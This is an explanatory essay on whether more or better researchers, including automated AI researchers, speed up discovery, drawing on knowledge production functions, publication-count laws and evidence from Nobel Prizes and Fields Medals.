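# Returns to research talent, and whether automating research with AI speeds up discovery

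## The question and its terms

Returns to research talent are the gains in discovery that follow when a field gets more researchers, or better ones. Economists study them to explain economic growth, and forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) study them because AI systems may soon do much of the thinking that research needs. Work on the subject usually starts from the old observation that a small share of scientists writes a large share of the papers, and that citations and prizes are similarly concentrated. Statisticians call such distributions heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large values make up a large share of the total.

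Some people argue that if a few minds make most discoveries, many more minds, or better ones, should multiply discovery, and that AI might supply both. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems already write most of the code inside the companies that build them. Once such systems match human experts at AI research, and if they cost about as much to run as today's, one leading company's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

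The conclusion does not follow from a heavy tail alone. A heavy tail describes what scientists produced with the instruments, students and open problems they had. It does not show how much more the world would discover with ten copies of each star scientist, because nine of the ten might chase the same result or wait for the same telescope. Differences in pay do not show this either. Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows trends in AI, points out that superstar AI researchers would earn far more than their colleagues even if they were only slightly better.

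### Average and marginal return

Suppose nine scientists share a laboratory's only microscope and produce 45 results a year between them. The laboratory hires a tenth, as able as the rest, and output rises to 46. The average return is now 4.6 results per scientist, but the marginal return, meaning the extra output from a little more of one input while the others stay fixed, is 1. Ten more scientists would add at most ten results, not the 46 you would predict from the average, because each one lengthens the queue for the microscope. If the laboratory buys a second microscope, the same tenth scientist might add five or six.

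Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has pointed out that an air force gains little from hiring pilots once it has run out of planes. He wanted people to think about intelligence the same way, asking how much being smarter helps with a given task and what becomes scarce when intelligence is plentiful. The passage appears in *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution.

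### More researchers, faster researchers, better researchers

"More thinking" can mean more researchers of the same ability, the same researchers working faster, or better researchers. The returns to quantity (how much adding researchers of equal ability speeds up discovery) may differ from the returns to quality (how much having better researchers, but no more of them, speeds it up).

Adding researchers can lead to duplicated work. A factory that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least double its output, but a second copy of the same paper is worth almost nothing, as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Extra researchers help only as far as someone can split the problem into different useful parts and combine the results. Some work is hard to split. Trammell imagines trying to double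 a robot factory's productivity within ten minutes. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do it, because they must find, install and test one improvement before they can start on the next. AI researchers would have an advantage in working together, since copies can share code and experiment logs without years of schooling. But they would also tend to think alike, and Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than an Einstein and a Bohr.

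Speed gets round part of this difficulty, because a faster researcher finishes a chain of dependent steps sooner. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compares this to computers, where a fast processor can always do the work of several slow ones but the reverse is not always true. Faster thinking does not, however, make equipment more available. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) remarks that if every astronomer thought twice as fast, they would be twice as frustrated about telescope time. He suggests a rough test of whether thinking or equipment limits a field, which is whether its facilities run around the clock. Most laboratories close at night so that people can sleep, and he infers that thinking holds them back more than apparatus does. Particle accelerators and large telescopes, by contrast, are scheduled so that no minute is wasted. The test is clever but crude,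 since a laboratory that is closed for the night may still be waiting for a cell culture to grow.

Researcher quality matters most when a problem is too hard for some researchers, however many of them work on it. Economists' standard model of research measures all researchers in a single unit, so it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the original GPT models at the AI company OpenAI. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reasonably finds this implausible. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) to orchard robots that easily pick the low apples but cannot reach the high ones. In March 2026, Cunningham and Shetty estimated that an agent could improve an already well-optimised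 algorithm by about as much as a week to a month of professional labour would. A second run did not add that much again, because the agent had already found the improvements within its reach.

Yudkowsky informally ranked the quality of minds first, their size and speed next, and their number last. His clearest argument is that no number of chimpanzees can match one human. This shows that quality beats number when the gap in ability is very wide, but it is much weaker evidence about the gap between a good researcher and an excellent one, which is what the heavy tail concerns.

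Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* imagines three AI companies with the same computing power but researchers who differ in number, speed and quality. The ordinary company has 4,000 researchers and a year to work. The hobbled company has 800, none better than today's median, and only a week. The automated company has 200,000, all world-class, and each gets fifty years of working time. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that the ordinary company would need at most a tenth of its year to match the hobbled one's progress. They reason that the step up to the automated company should be at least as large, so it would progress at least ten times as fast as the ordinary one, and more probably twenty.

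Even this optimistic guess implies steeply falling returns. The automated company has 2,500 times the working hours but only a twentyfold gain in pace, so pace grows only as hours to the power 0.38, even if none of the gain comes from quality. The symmetry is more doubtful. A wheat field that loses nearly all its water yields far less, but one with a hundred times more water than it needs yields hardly more. Greenblatt and Lifland answer that the computing power behind AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in about twelve years, so today's mix of people and machines is unlikely to sit at exactly the point where extra labour stops helping. This is reasonable, but only experiments that vary the labour could confirm it.

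### The knowledge production function

Economists compress these considerations into a formula, the knowledge production function, which descends from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write it for AI companies as

pace = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

The pace is how much technology improves in a given time, and A is the level it has already reached. For an AI company, A might be the efficiency of its algorithms, which rises as a model of given ability takes less computing power to train. K is equipment, which in AI research is mainly experiment compute, the computing power a company uses to test ideas rather than to train its final models or serve customers. L is thinking, by people or machines. The function F combines K and L into research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the scale for the field.

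The exponent λ, the parallelisation parameter, measures how the pace responds to research effort. Doubling effort multiplies the pace by 2 to the power λ. If λ = 1, doubling effort doubles the pace. If λ = 0.5, doubling effort raises the pace by only 41 per cent, doubling the pace takes four times the effort, and raising it tenfold takes a hundred times the effort. Economists call this shortfall from proportional gains "stepping on toes", because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. λ is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input grows by 1 per cent and the others are held fixed.

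Almost everyone who uses the formula treats λ as a constant. Trammell objects that with a constant λ, however small, a company with enough researchers could make progress at any speed, and the robot factory example shows why that cannot be right. He would cap research effort at the amount that can be used with existing tools for dividing and coordinating work. Those tools are also improving, but nobody has yet measured how fast.

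The exponent φ, the idea-difficulty parameter, describes how past progress affects the next advance. Suppose φ = 0.5 and the level of technology, A, quadruples. The factor A^φ doubles, so with constant effort the pace of advance also doubles. But that pace now adds to a level four times as high, so the growth rate halves. Whenever φ is below 1, each further proportional gain takes more effort than the last. One reason, according to Tadepalli, is that researchers can make each discovery only once. For example, AI developers have already learned to remove duplicate text from their training data and cannot learn it again.

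The two exponents together give the returns parameter, r = λ/(1−φ), the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. With both exponents at 0.5, r is 1. If technology supplies its own researchers, as better AI would, growth would hold steady at an r of 1, speed up above it and slow down below it. In the example, AI that is four times as efficient lets a company run four times as many AI researchers on the same machines. Four times the effort doubles the growth rate, which exactly offsets the earlier halving. Estimates of r for AI software include values above and below 1. The arithmetic assumes that research effort rises in proportion to the number of AI researchers while the equipment stays the same.

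Whether it does depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input replaces another. Suppose researchers' wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing power. A company that keeps its costs down will then use σ per cent more computing power per researcher. At one extreme, σ = 0, the inputs are perfect complements, like pilots and planes that fly with one pilot each, and a surplus of either is useless. At the other, where σ is infinite, they are perfect substitutes, like two brands of the same fuel. To see what lies between, give equipment and thinking equal weight in F, start both at 1, and multiply thinking by 100 while equipment stays where it was. With λ = 0.5 the results are these:

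| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Research effort | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 30 | 5.5 |
| Infinite | 50.5 | 7.1 |

Research effort has an upper limit only when σ is below 1. At σ = 0.5, in this example, it can never more than double, even with unlimited thinking. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ for AI companies fall on opposite sides of 1.

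The formula doesn't represent quality separately, since L is a single number. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, account for it by multiplying the number of AI researchers by their capability raised to some power. This simplifies calculation, but enough weak copies still equal one strong one, so the problem with the first-year students remains. Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, some of which AI can do. More copies speed up those tasks but not the others, so a self-sustaining acceleration needs both cheaper copies and more capable ones. Cunningham and colleagues concede that the true shape of the function is unclear, because it depends on returns to intelligence that economists understand poorly.

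### Two readings of the evidence

One view is that returns to intelligence are high and that gains in intelligence can lead to further gains. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still cleverer machines, and he called the result an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky restated the idea using a quantity from nuclear physics, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. If each improvement in an AI system leads to less than one further improvement of the same size, progress dies out. If it leads to slightly more than one, progress compounds much as the world economy does, and if it leads to far more in quick succession, progress explodes. He thought an explosion likely, chiefly because of human evolution. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzees', and he saw no sign in the fossil record that each gain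 in intelligence took much longer than the one before. He also cited a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a "World Team" that chose its moves by vote, typically with about 5,000 voters, as a case where greater numbers did not make up for lesser skill. Both pieces of evidence are weak. Yudkowsky admits that the fossil record provides almost no quantitative data, and he later added that Kasparov had been reading his opponents' online discussions during the game.

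On the opposing view, returns to research effort fall as a field advances, and inputs other than thinking determine how fast it moves. Chan and colleagues, who urge governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion, list the frictions: ideas that get harder to find, limits on computing power and data, tasks that AI cannot yet do, and processes that simply take time, such as training runs of three months or more. In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti reach a similar view from the history of the American economy. They find that "weak links", the tasks that improve slowly, hold back the growth that automation brings. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the feedback in AI itself. They reckoned that each one-point rise on an index of AI capability would have to make AI research 15 per cent more productive for progress to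 accelerate unaided, and that the actual figure had been about 9 per cent, though rising. Both camps broadly accept that the number of scientists has grown enormously since 1970 without a matching rise in the speed of progress. Yudkowsky blames bureaucracy, stubborn elders and the slowness of human speech, from which AI researchers might be free. If the cause is instead that the remaining discoveries are harder, AI researchers will meet the same difficulty.

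## Publication counts: how much the most productive authors write

In 1926 Alfred Lotka, a statistician at an American insurance company, counted the entries for each chemist whose name began with A or B in the 1907–1916 index of *Chemical Abstracts*, a periodical that summarised the chemical literature. *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity* (Bensman and Smolinsky, 2016) re-examines his figures for these 6,891 chemists, who had 22,934 works between them. Nearly 58 per cent had a single work, while the Swiss biochemist Emil Abderhalden had 346. Lotka found much the same pattern among 1,325 physicists in a historical table of outstanding contributions to physics.

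Lotka concluded from these counts that the number of authors with n papers is about 1/n² of the number with one, a rule now known as Lotka's law. For every 100 authors with one paper, there are about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. A rule like this, in which frequency falls as a fixed power of size, is called a power law. Lotka measured powers of 1.89 for the chemists and 2.02 for the physicists, which the law rounds to 2.

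An inverse-square law doesn't by itself determine what share of papers the top 1 per cent of authors write. Authors with n papers are 1/n² as numerous as authors with one, but each has n papers, so as a group they write 1/n as many. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without bound, so the law only works with a limit on how many papers one author can write, and the top share depends on that limit. If the limit is 100 papers, the top 1 per cent of authors write about 19 per cent of all papers. If it is 1,000, they write about 38 per cent, even though only about one author in 180 then has more than 100 papers.

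Lotka could not measure this extreme tail well. He fitted his law only up to 30 works, because so few chemists had written more than that that the counts were erratic. Those few had written a sixth of all the works. Later counts have often produced a different exponent. Ahmad, Batcha and Jahina (2019), in *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications*, looked at 23,460 authors of papers on AI from 2008 to 2017. They found that 81 per cent had only one paper and that the best-fitting exponent was 2.84. They concluded that the inverse-square law holds, but their statistical test rejects it. In their data, the top 1 per cent of authors account for only about 6 per cent of the author credits.

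### Shockley's product of skills

Shockley (1957) reported in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* that some research workers publish at least fifty times as fast as others, a far wider gap than in how fast people run a mile or speak. Among 88 research staff at Brookhaven National Laboratory, he found a log-normal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the number of papers followed a bell curve.

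Shockley's explanation was that the skills behind a paper multiply. A scientist has to find a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, write it up and persist through the journal's objections. According to the blog The Incidental Economist, Shockley thought at least eight such factors mattered. A scientist who is 50 per cent better than a colleague at each of eight would publish 1.5 to the eighth power, or about 26, times as much. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and the sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve, so publication counts should be roughly log-normal.

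In the model, modest differences in skill can make output quite concentrated. Suppose the eight skills are independent, and a scientist one standard deviation above the typical level in any of them is 1.5 times as good at it. The top 1 per cent would then write about 12 per cent of the papers. Improving one skill also adds the most papers for people who are already good at the others. A 50 per cent improvement means ten extra papers for someone who would have written twenty, and one for someone who would have written two. But a scientist who entirely lacks one of the skills publishes nothing, and an AI system that only makes writing faster improves only one of the eight.

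Shockley's sample of 88 people was too small to show that the distribution was log-normal rather than a power law. The distinction matters because the two differ most for the rare authors at the top. Much larger samples also leave the question open. *Publish or perish*, by Fronczak, Fronczak and Hołyst, counted the papers of more than three million authors in physics, engineering and computing from 1969 to 2004. A log-normal fitted the counts well, but so did two power laws joined together, with an exponent of 1.67 for most authors and 2.87 for the most prolific.

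### How concentrated publishing is

*Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce* (Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans, 2014) found that about 15.2 million scientists published between 1996 and 2011 in journals covered by the database Scopus. Of these, 150,608, or just under 1 per cent, published in every one of the 16 years. This core wrote or co-wrote 41.7 per cent of all the papers and 87.1 per cent of the 3,190 papers with more than 1,000 citations.

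These figures are less extreme than they look. Anyone who publishes every year for 16 years has at least 16 papers by definition, and a scientist who started in 1998 or retired in 2009 could not qualify for the core. More importantly, 41.7 per cent is the share of papers with at least one core author, so it overstates how much the core wrote. Core scientists averaged 123 papers each and everyone else about five. Multiplying these averages by the numbers of people shows that the core filled about a fifth of the places on author lists, which is half the headline figure but still a lot for 1 per cent of scientists.

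*Top Research Performance Over Three Decades* (Kwiek and Roszka, 2024) followed 152,043 Polish scientists from 1992 to 2021. Throughout that period, the top 1 per cent wrote about 10 per cent of the output and the top 10 per cent wrote almost half. Even very prolific scientists write a limited share of a university department's papers, and earlier research described in the same paper found that leaving out the most productive scientists' papers lowered a department's citation scores only marginally.

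The best recent count for AI research is in *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which covers computer science papers on the preprint server arXiv. Most of the growth in computer science papers there since 2010 has come from AI. The study divides the credit for each paper equally among its authors. In 2025, 2,512 of the 308,583 authors, or 0.8 per cent, each had more than four papers' worth of credit, and together they had about 11 per cent of all the credit.

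Azad and Banu (2024), in *Publication Trends in Artificial Intelligence Conferences*, counted names instead and got a far more dramatic result. At CVPR 2023, a leading computer-vision conference, the 1 per cent or so of authors with at least five papers appeared on more than half of all the papers. One person's name was on over 80 papers that year at the eleven conferences they studied. At another conference, IJCAI, which limits each author to eight submissions a year, authors with five or more papers appeared on less than 3 per cent. A submission limit cannot change anyone's ability, so at least some of the concentration at CVPR must come from its rules and habits. (Prolific authors may also have responded to the limit by sending their other papers elsewhere.)

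The share of papers written by the most productive authors also depends on which scientists are counted. Daniel and Todd (2021), in *How much does performance differ between people?*, estimated that among scientists with long careers the top 1 per cent write only 4.0 per cent of the papers and receive about 7 per cent of the citations. For comparison, in a bell curve fitted to output in jobs of medium complexity, such as cooking, the top 1 per cent produce 3.7 per cent. The long-career group excludes the many people who publish once during a doctorate and then leave research, and including them raises the top authors' share. Estimates of the top 1 per cent's share of papers therefore run from 4 per cent to more than half, and much of that range reflects differences in who is counted and how credit is given.

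### Price's square-root law

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, proposed in the 1960s that half the papers in a field come from the square root of its total number of authors. In a field of 10,000 authors, 100 would write half the papers.

Lotka's chemists do not fit Price's law, under which the square root of the number of authors write half the papers. The square root of 6,891 is 83, so 83 chemists should have written half of the 22,934 works. But all the chemists with more than 30 works wrote only 3,818 between them. Abderhalden wrote the most, 346, so there were at least 12 such chemists. Even if there were only 12, and the next 71 had 30 works each, the top 83 would have written at most 26 per cent of the works. Price's law does not follow from Lotka's law either. If 10,000 authors obey the inverse-square law up to 78 papers, where it predicts a single author, about 850 of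 them write half the papers, whereas Price's law predicts 100.

The rule that the square root of the number of authors write half the papers fails by a wide margin in large populations. The square root of the 15.2 million scientists in Scopus is about 3,900, but even the 150,608 scientists of the continuous core, nearly forty times as many, were on fewer than half the papers. In computer science, the square root of the number of authors in 2025 is 556. Those 556 people would each have needed credit for about 137 papers that year to account for half the total, but the 2,512 most productive authors averaged about seven.

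Price's law, which holds that the square root of the number of authors in a field write half its papers, fits small fields no better. *Global trends and thematic evolution in online consultation with digital health technologies* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found 14,660 authors in research on online medical consultation. The law predicts that 121 of them would write half the papers, but even the 309 authors with three or more papers wrote only 24 per cent. In research on communicating climate change, *Dispersion and Disparity* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2022) used a formula of Price's to identify 16 core authors, who had written 5.7 per cent of the papers. Price's law greatly exaggerates how few people a field depends on.

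### Shared credit, laboratory heads and namesakes

Lotka credited each joint paper to its senior author alone, so a chemist's total could include work that assistants had done. He noted that a figure like Abderhalden's was not the product of one person. Giving full credit to every name on a paper instead inflates the totals of people in large collaborations. Martin, Ball and colleagues (2013), in *Coauthorship and citation in scientific publishing*, listed the fifty most prolific authors in the *Physical Review* journals from 1893 to 2009. When they dropped papers with fifty or more authors, which were less than 1 per cent of the total, only one of the fifty people stayed on the list. Most of the others were members of large physics collaborations, in which hundreds of people each get credit for a whole paper whenever the group publishes.

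Dividing the credit for each paper equally among its authors removes most of this effect, but the top fifth of *Physical Review* authors still wrote about four fifths of the papers. Petersen, Wang and Stanley (2009) use equal shares in *Methods for measuring the citations and productivity of scientists across time*, but acknowledge that this method undervalues the people who did most of the work and overvalues those who did least.

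Laboratory heads are the hardest case. The head of a large group usually appears on all its papers, and may have chosen the problems, which could matter more than anything else, or may only have raised the money. The list of authors looks the same either way. Azad and Banu doubt that anyone can contribute substantially to 25 papers at one conference in one year. The 2025 paper *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* raises the possibility of gift authorship, in which a paper lists someone who did little or none of the work. In November 2025 the data company Clarivate excluded 432 people from its annual list of highly cited researchers over "extreme levels of publication", as Grove (2026) reported in *Do we really need to worry about hyper-prolific authors?*

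A database can overstate a scientist's output by merging two people called J. Wang, or understate it by splitting the record of a woman who changed her surname. Ioannidis and colleagues checked 20 members of their continuous core by hand and found that each was a single person. Of 20 authors outside the core, five had names so common that nobody could be sure whether each was one person.

### Talent, luck and accumulated advantage

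Even perfect counts would not show why some people publish so much more than others. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that well-known scientists get more credit than obscure ones for similar work. He called this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have much receive more. Credit brings grants, students and equipment, which lead to more papers.

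Advantages that build on themselves can produce large gaps between people of identical ability. If two equally good scientists start with one paper each, and each new paper goes to one of them at random, with odds in proportion to the papers each already has, then after many papers every possible split is equally likely. Half the time, one ends up with more than three times as many papers as the other because of early luck alone.

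There is some evidence that accumulated advantage partly shapes real careers. Fronczak and colleagues followed scientists who started publishing in the same year and kept going for at least 18 years. Early on, few of them had published very many papers, and the distribution developed a heavy tail only as the group aged. Petersen and colleagues saw the Matthew effect in the intervals between a scientist's successive papers in leading journals. Both patterns fit accumulated advantage, but they would also appear if some scientists' abilities matured faster than others'.

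In 2016, Roberta Sinatra and colleagues modeled the citations a paper receives as the product of a number p, which represents luck and is drawn for each paper from the same distribution for every scientist, and a number Q, which belongs to the scientist and stays roughly constant through a career. Someone with twice the Q gets twice the citations from equally lucky papers. The model accounts for their finding that a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to come at any point in the sequence of publications. They estimated that luck varies much more from one paper to the next than Q varies from one scientist to another, so a single famous paper is weak evidence about its author and a long record is much better evidence. Q reflects more than talent, since a scientist who spends a whole career in excellent laboratories will have a high and stable Q partly because of the laboratories.

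Hiring well and estimating the value of more good researchers both depend on how much of the difference between researchers can be predicted. Daniel and Todd distinguish performance measured afterwards from performance that could have been forecast. The first can have heavy tails even when the second does not. A lottery, for example, makes a few people very rich, but nobody can predict who they will be. Daniel and Todd found that performance in science is at least partly predictable. Past citations predict later citations and prizes, and in mathematics so do scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The Olympiad scores are better evidence of ability, because pupils compete before they have grants or students. Even so, the review left Daniel and Todd a little less confident than before that predictable differences are often extremely large.

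Data on computer scientists who publish on arXiv give a rough idea of how well past output predicts later output. Of the 2,512 most productive authors of 2025, 90 per cent had published there in 2021, compared with 22 per cent of all authors. But only 558 had been in the same top group four years earlier. Li and colleagues also followed people who ranked in the top 5 per cent for 2018–2020 and published in both 2021 and 2025. Between those two years, 56 per cent increased their output and 43 per cent reduced it. Some lasting quality separates prolific authors from the rest, but it predicts who will be near the top much better than who will be at the very top.

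### Why concentration does not reveal marginal returns

Even if the best scientists are much better than the others and will remain so, the publication counts are compatible with very different gains from adding more scientists like them.

Suppose a field has one star and ten colleagues, and the star works ten times as fast as each colleague. Together they produce 100 results a year, divided in proportion to speed, so the star has 50 and each colleague has 5. If a second, equally fast star joins, total speed rises by half, from 20 units to 30. The effect on the total number of results depends on the parallelisation parameter, λ, introduced with the knowledge production function.

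| λ | Total results a year | Added by the second star | Results per star | Results per colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 122 | 22 | 41 | 4.1 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 33 | 3.3 |

When λ is 0, the total number of results doesn't depend on the scientists, who only compete to find them first. All three fields had identical publication counts before the second star arrived, so nobody could have predicted from the counts whether the newcomer would add 50 results or none.

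Trends in authors and papers over time are weak evidence about λ. On arXiv, the numbers of computer science authors and papers both nearly doubled between 2021 and 2025. In *Physical Review*, over more than a century, the number of authors doubled about every 10.4 years and the number of papers every 11.8. Papers per author stayed close to constant, which would suggest a λ of nearly 1. But funding, equipment and public interest grew at the same time as the number of authors, and the amount of discovery per paper can change. If a career requires a certain number of papers, scientists will write about that many whether discoveries are getting easier or harder.

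Heavy tails support one argument for more researchers. If progress depends on the few best papers, each extra paper is another chance to produce one. Petersen and colleagues measured each paper's citations against the average for its journal and year. The share of papers with more than x times that average fell roughly as 1/x². With a tail of that shape, citations to the most-cited paper grow as the square root of the number of papers. Four times as many papers should therefore produce a top paper cited about twice as much, a positive but diminishing return. This assumes that the extra researchers would be as good as the present ones and would find equally promising problems, which is disputed.

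Publication counts are better evidence about the effect of replacing a researcher than of adding one. The 88 Brookhaven staff Shockley studied had the same employer and broadly the same facilities, yet they differed enormously in how much they published. Replacing one typical member of staff with one of the best would very probably have raised the laboratory's output. But that is the return to quality when the other 87 people stay the same, and replacing all 88 at once might have brought much less per person.

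The counts also can't show whether returns to ability rise or fall, because ability has no natural unit. Suppose five researchers, ranked from weakest to strongest, write 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 papers. If we score their ability as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, each extra point adds more papers than the last, so returns are rising. If we score it as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, each point adds one paper, so returns are constant. If we score it as 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256, each point adds less than the last, so returns are falling. All three scales rank the researchers in the same order and fit the data perfectly.

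An IQ score is based on where someone ranks in the population, and test designers convert the ranks into a bell curve by convention. So although intelligence follows a bell curve and scientific output has a heavy tail, it doesn't follow, as people often infer, that a little more intelligence is worth a great deal. If test designers had chosen a heavy-tailed scale, the apparent explosion in returns would disappear. To learn whether returns rise or fall, one needs a unit that doesn't depend on the test's scale, such as the money spent on training a researcher or the computing power spent on training an AI model. One can then measure how much discovery increases with each doubling, which lists of authors and papers don't show.

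## Nobel Prizes and Fields Medals as measures of research output

A paper count gives a minor result the same weight as a major discovery. Peter Higgs, who predicted the Higgs boson, had published only 25 papers when he won the Nobel Prize at 84, whereas Sigmund Freud published 330, according to *The Science of Science* (Wang and Barabási, 2021). Prize committees try to judge importance directly, so prizes look like better evidence of how much researchers discover. But the committees also follow rules that determine much of the winner count in advance, which limits its use as a measure of research output.

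### Fixed numbers, few winners and long delays

Each year there is one Nobel Prize in physics, one in chemistry and one in physiology or medicine, and at most three people can share each. The Taipei Times (2020) reported that 23 of the 30 prizes awarded from 1920 to 1930 went to one scientist, but in the first twenty years of this century only four went to one scientist and 41 went to three. The number of laureates has therefore risen because committees split the prizes among more people, and it cannot rise much further.

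The three-person limit may also affect which work wins. *Scientific elite revisited* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2020) compared laureates' prize-winning papers with their other papers from about the same time. Of the prize-winning papers, 61 per cent had one or two authors, against 53 per cent of the others. So prizes make discovery look slightly more like the work of individuals than it is.

Dead scientists cannot win a Nobel Prize, and laureates wait 17.6 years on average for recognition, so a discovery whose importance emerges slowly may never get one. The prizes are also concentrated in a few fields. John Ioannidis and colleagues divided science into 114 fields and found that five of them won more than half of the science Nobels from 1995 to 2017, according to Lab Manager's *Nobel Prize-Winning Work Is Concentrated in Minority of Scientific Fields* (2020). In *A Nobel opportunity for interdisciplinarity*,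 Szell, Ma and Sinatra (2018) criticize the prize for keeping to the traditional disciplines while research increasingly crosses them.

The biggest problem with using prizes to measure returns is that their number is fixed. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, who make ten important discoveries a year, and one annual prize. If the field grows to 10,000 researchers of the same ability and still has one prize, prizes per researcher fall tenfold. If the parallelisation parameter, λ, is 1, the field now makes 100 important discoveries a year. If λ is 0.5 it makes 32, and if λ is 0 it still makes ten. Prizes per researcher fall by the same amount in all three cases, so the fall is not evidence of diminishing returns.

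The importance of the winning discovery can change, though. If the ten discoveries from a year before the growth and the 100 from a year after it come from the same distribution, each of the 110 is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the best comes from the later year is 100 in 110, or 91 per cent. With 32 discoveries in the later year the chance is 76 per cent, and with ten it is 50 per cent. If committees pick the best work of each year, a growing field with high returns to quantity should have better and better winners. Two people have asked scientists to judge whether winners have improved.

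### Laureates before the prize

Researchers can also use prizes to identify exceptional scientists and compare their careers with other people's. Li and colleagues reconstructed the careers of 545 of the 590 people who won a science Nobel up to 2016. They matched each of the 177 laureates whose first paper appeared after 1960 with 20 randomly chosen scientists from the same discipline who had started publishing in the same year. The 3,540 matched scientists all had careers of at least ten years and well-kept Google Scholar profiles, so they were probably more successful than the average scientist.

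In their first five years of publishing, the future laureates averaged 11.15 papers each and the others 6.59. Joint papers accounted for most of the difference. The gap in quality was much wider. A laureate's paper was about six times as likely to be a hit, defined as a paper in the top 1 per cent of its field and year by citations over ten years. Multiplying the two ratios suggests that the future laureates wrote roughly ten times as many hits. This figure is approximate, partly because Li and colleagues had to take the two groups' citations from different databases, which divide science into fields differently. But a large gap remained when they left out the laureates who had already published their prize-winning work in those five years.

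In other respects, laureates' careers look ordinary. Apart from the prize-winning work, their most-cited papers come at random points in their sequence of publications, as other scientists' do. The prize-winning work tends to come early, probably because the prize can't be awarded posthumously and people who make their discovery young are more likely to live long enough to win. Most scientists have one hot streak, a period when their papers are unusually good, but laureates average 1.93. Laureates' streaks most often last about 5.2 years, compared with 3.7 for typical scientists.

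The same four researchers published a summary titled *Nobel laureates are almost the same as us* (2019). The title fits the timing of good papers within a career, but the number of good papers differs enormously between laureates and other scientists.

Two things limit what the comparison shows about ability. Li and colleagues started with prizewinners and looked back, so they could not say how many scientists with equally brilliant beginnings never won anything. Circumstances also matter. The economists Ham, Quistorff and Weinberg found that future laureates began their prize-winning work sooner if they had just moved or were working in several places. Tian et al. (2025), in *The distinctive innovation patterns and network embeddedness of scientific prizewinners*, found that prizewinners' collaborations were shorter, overlapped less and exposed them to new topics more often than those of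 similar scientists who had not won. However, neither finding rules out the possibility that able people are simply freer to move and choose their collaborators.

### Fields medallists and near-winners

Mathematics has no Nobel Prize. Its most prestigious award is the Fields Medal, which two to four mathematicians under 40 receive every four years. The medal is useful for research because its rules exclude many people who were as good as the winners, so the two groups can be compared. The number of medals has often depended on how much money was in the fund. Oded Schramm, a pioneer in probability theory, would almost certainly have won if he had been born three weeks and a day later, according to his New York Times obituary.

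Borjas and Doran (2013), in *Prizes and Productivity*, used such near-winners as a comparison group. They compared 47 medallists with 43 contenders, who had won at least one of six other major prizes but never the Fields Medal. From the mathematicians who met this description, they chose those whose papers from their eligible years had attracted the most citations a year. Members of both groups averaged 3.4 papers a year between the ages of 20 and 39, but their output diverged after that. Once Borjas and Doran had adjusted for age, calendar year and lasting differences between individuals, winning the medal was associated with a 24 per cent fall in annual papers relative to the contenders. The medallists' later papers also attracted fewer citations each, and the medallists took on slightly fewer students.

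About half of the 24 per cent fall in medallists' output came from working in unfamiliar fields. Before the medal, about 5 per cent of each group's papers were far from the fields in which the mathematicians had made their names. Afterwards the share rose to 10 per cent for the contenders and 25 per cent for the medallists. At four papers a year, that 15-point gap means the medal led to about 0.6 more such papers annually. Each took about 0.2 years longer to prepare, so together they used 12 per cent of a medallist's time. The rest of the fall may be due to leisure, or to the invitations and job offers that follow the medal.

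Two of the six prizes used to find contenders, the Abel and the Wolf, usually go to mathematicians late in their careers, so the comparison favours people who stayed productive. Borjas and Doran got similar results when they excluded the winners of those two prizes, so this bias is only a minor concern.

Winning a medal doesn't make anyone less able, and mathematicians need little equipment, so the fall in medallists' output must come mainly from how hard they worked and which problems they chose. A difference in output therefore isn't always a difference in talent, since the same person's output can change by a quarter for other reasons. Still, that change is small next to the tenfold gap in early hits between laureates and other scientists.

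Fewer papers also do not necessarily mean less discovery. Stephen Smale won the Fields Medal for work in topology, the study of the properties of shapes that survive stretching. He then turned to pendulums and electrical circuits, and went on to lay mathematical foundations for chaos theory. A count of his topology papers would have shown a decline and missed this later work.

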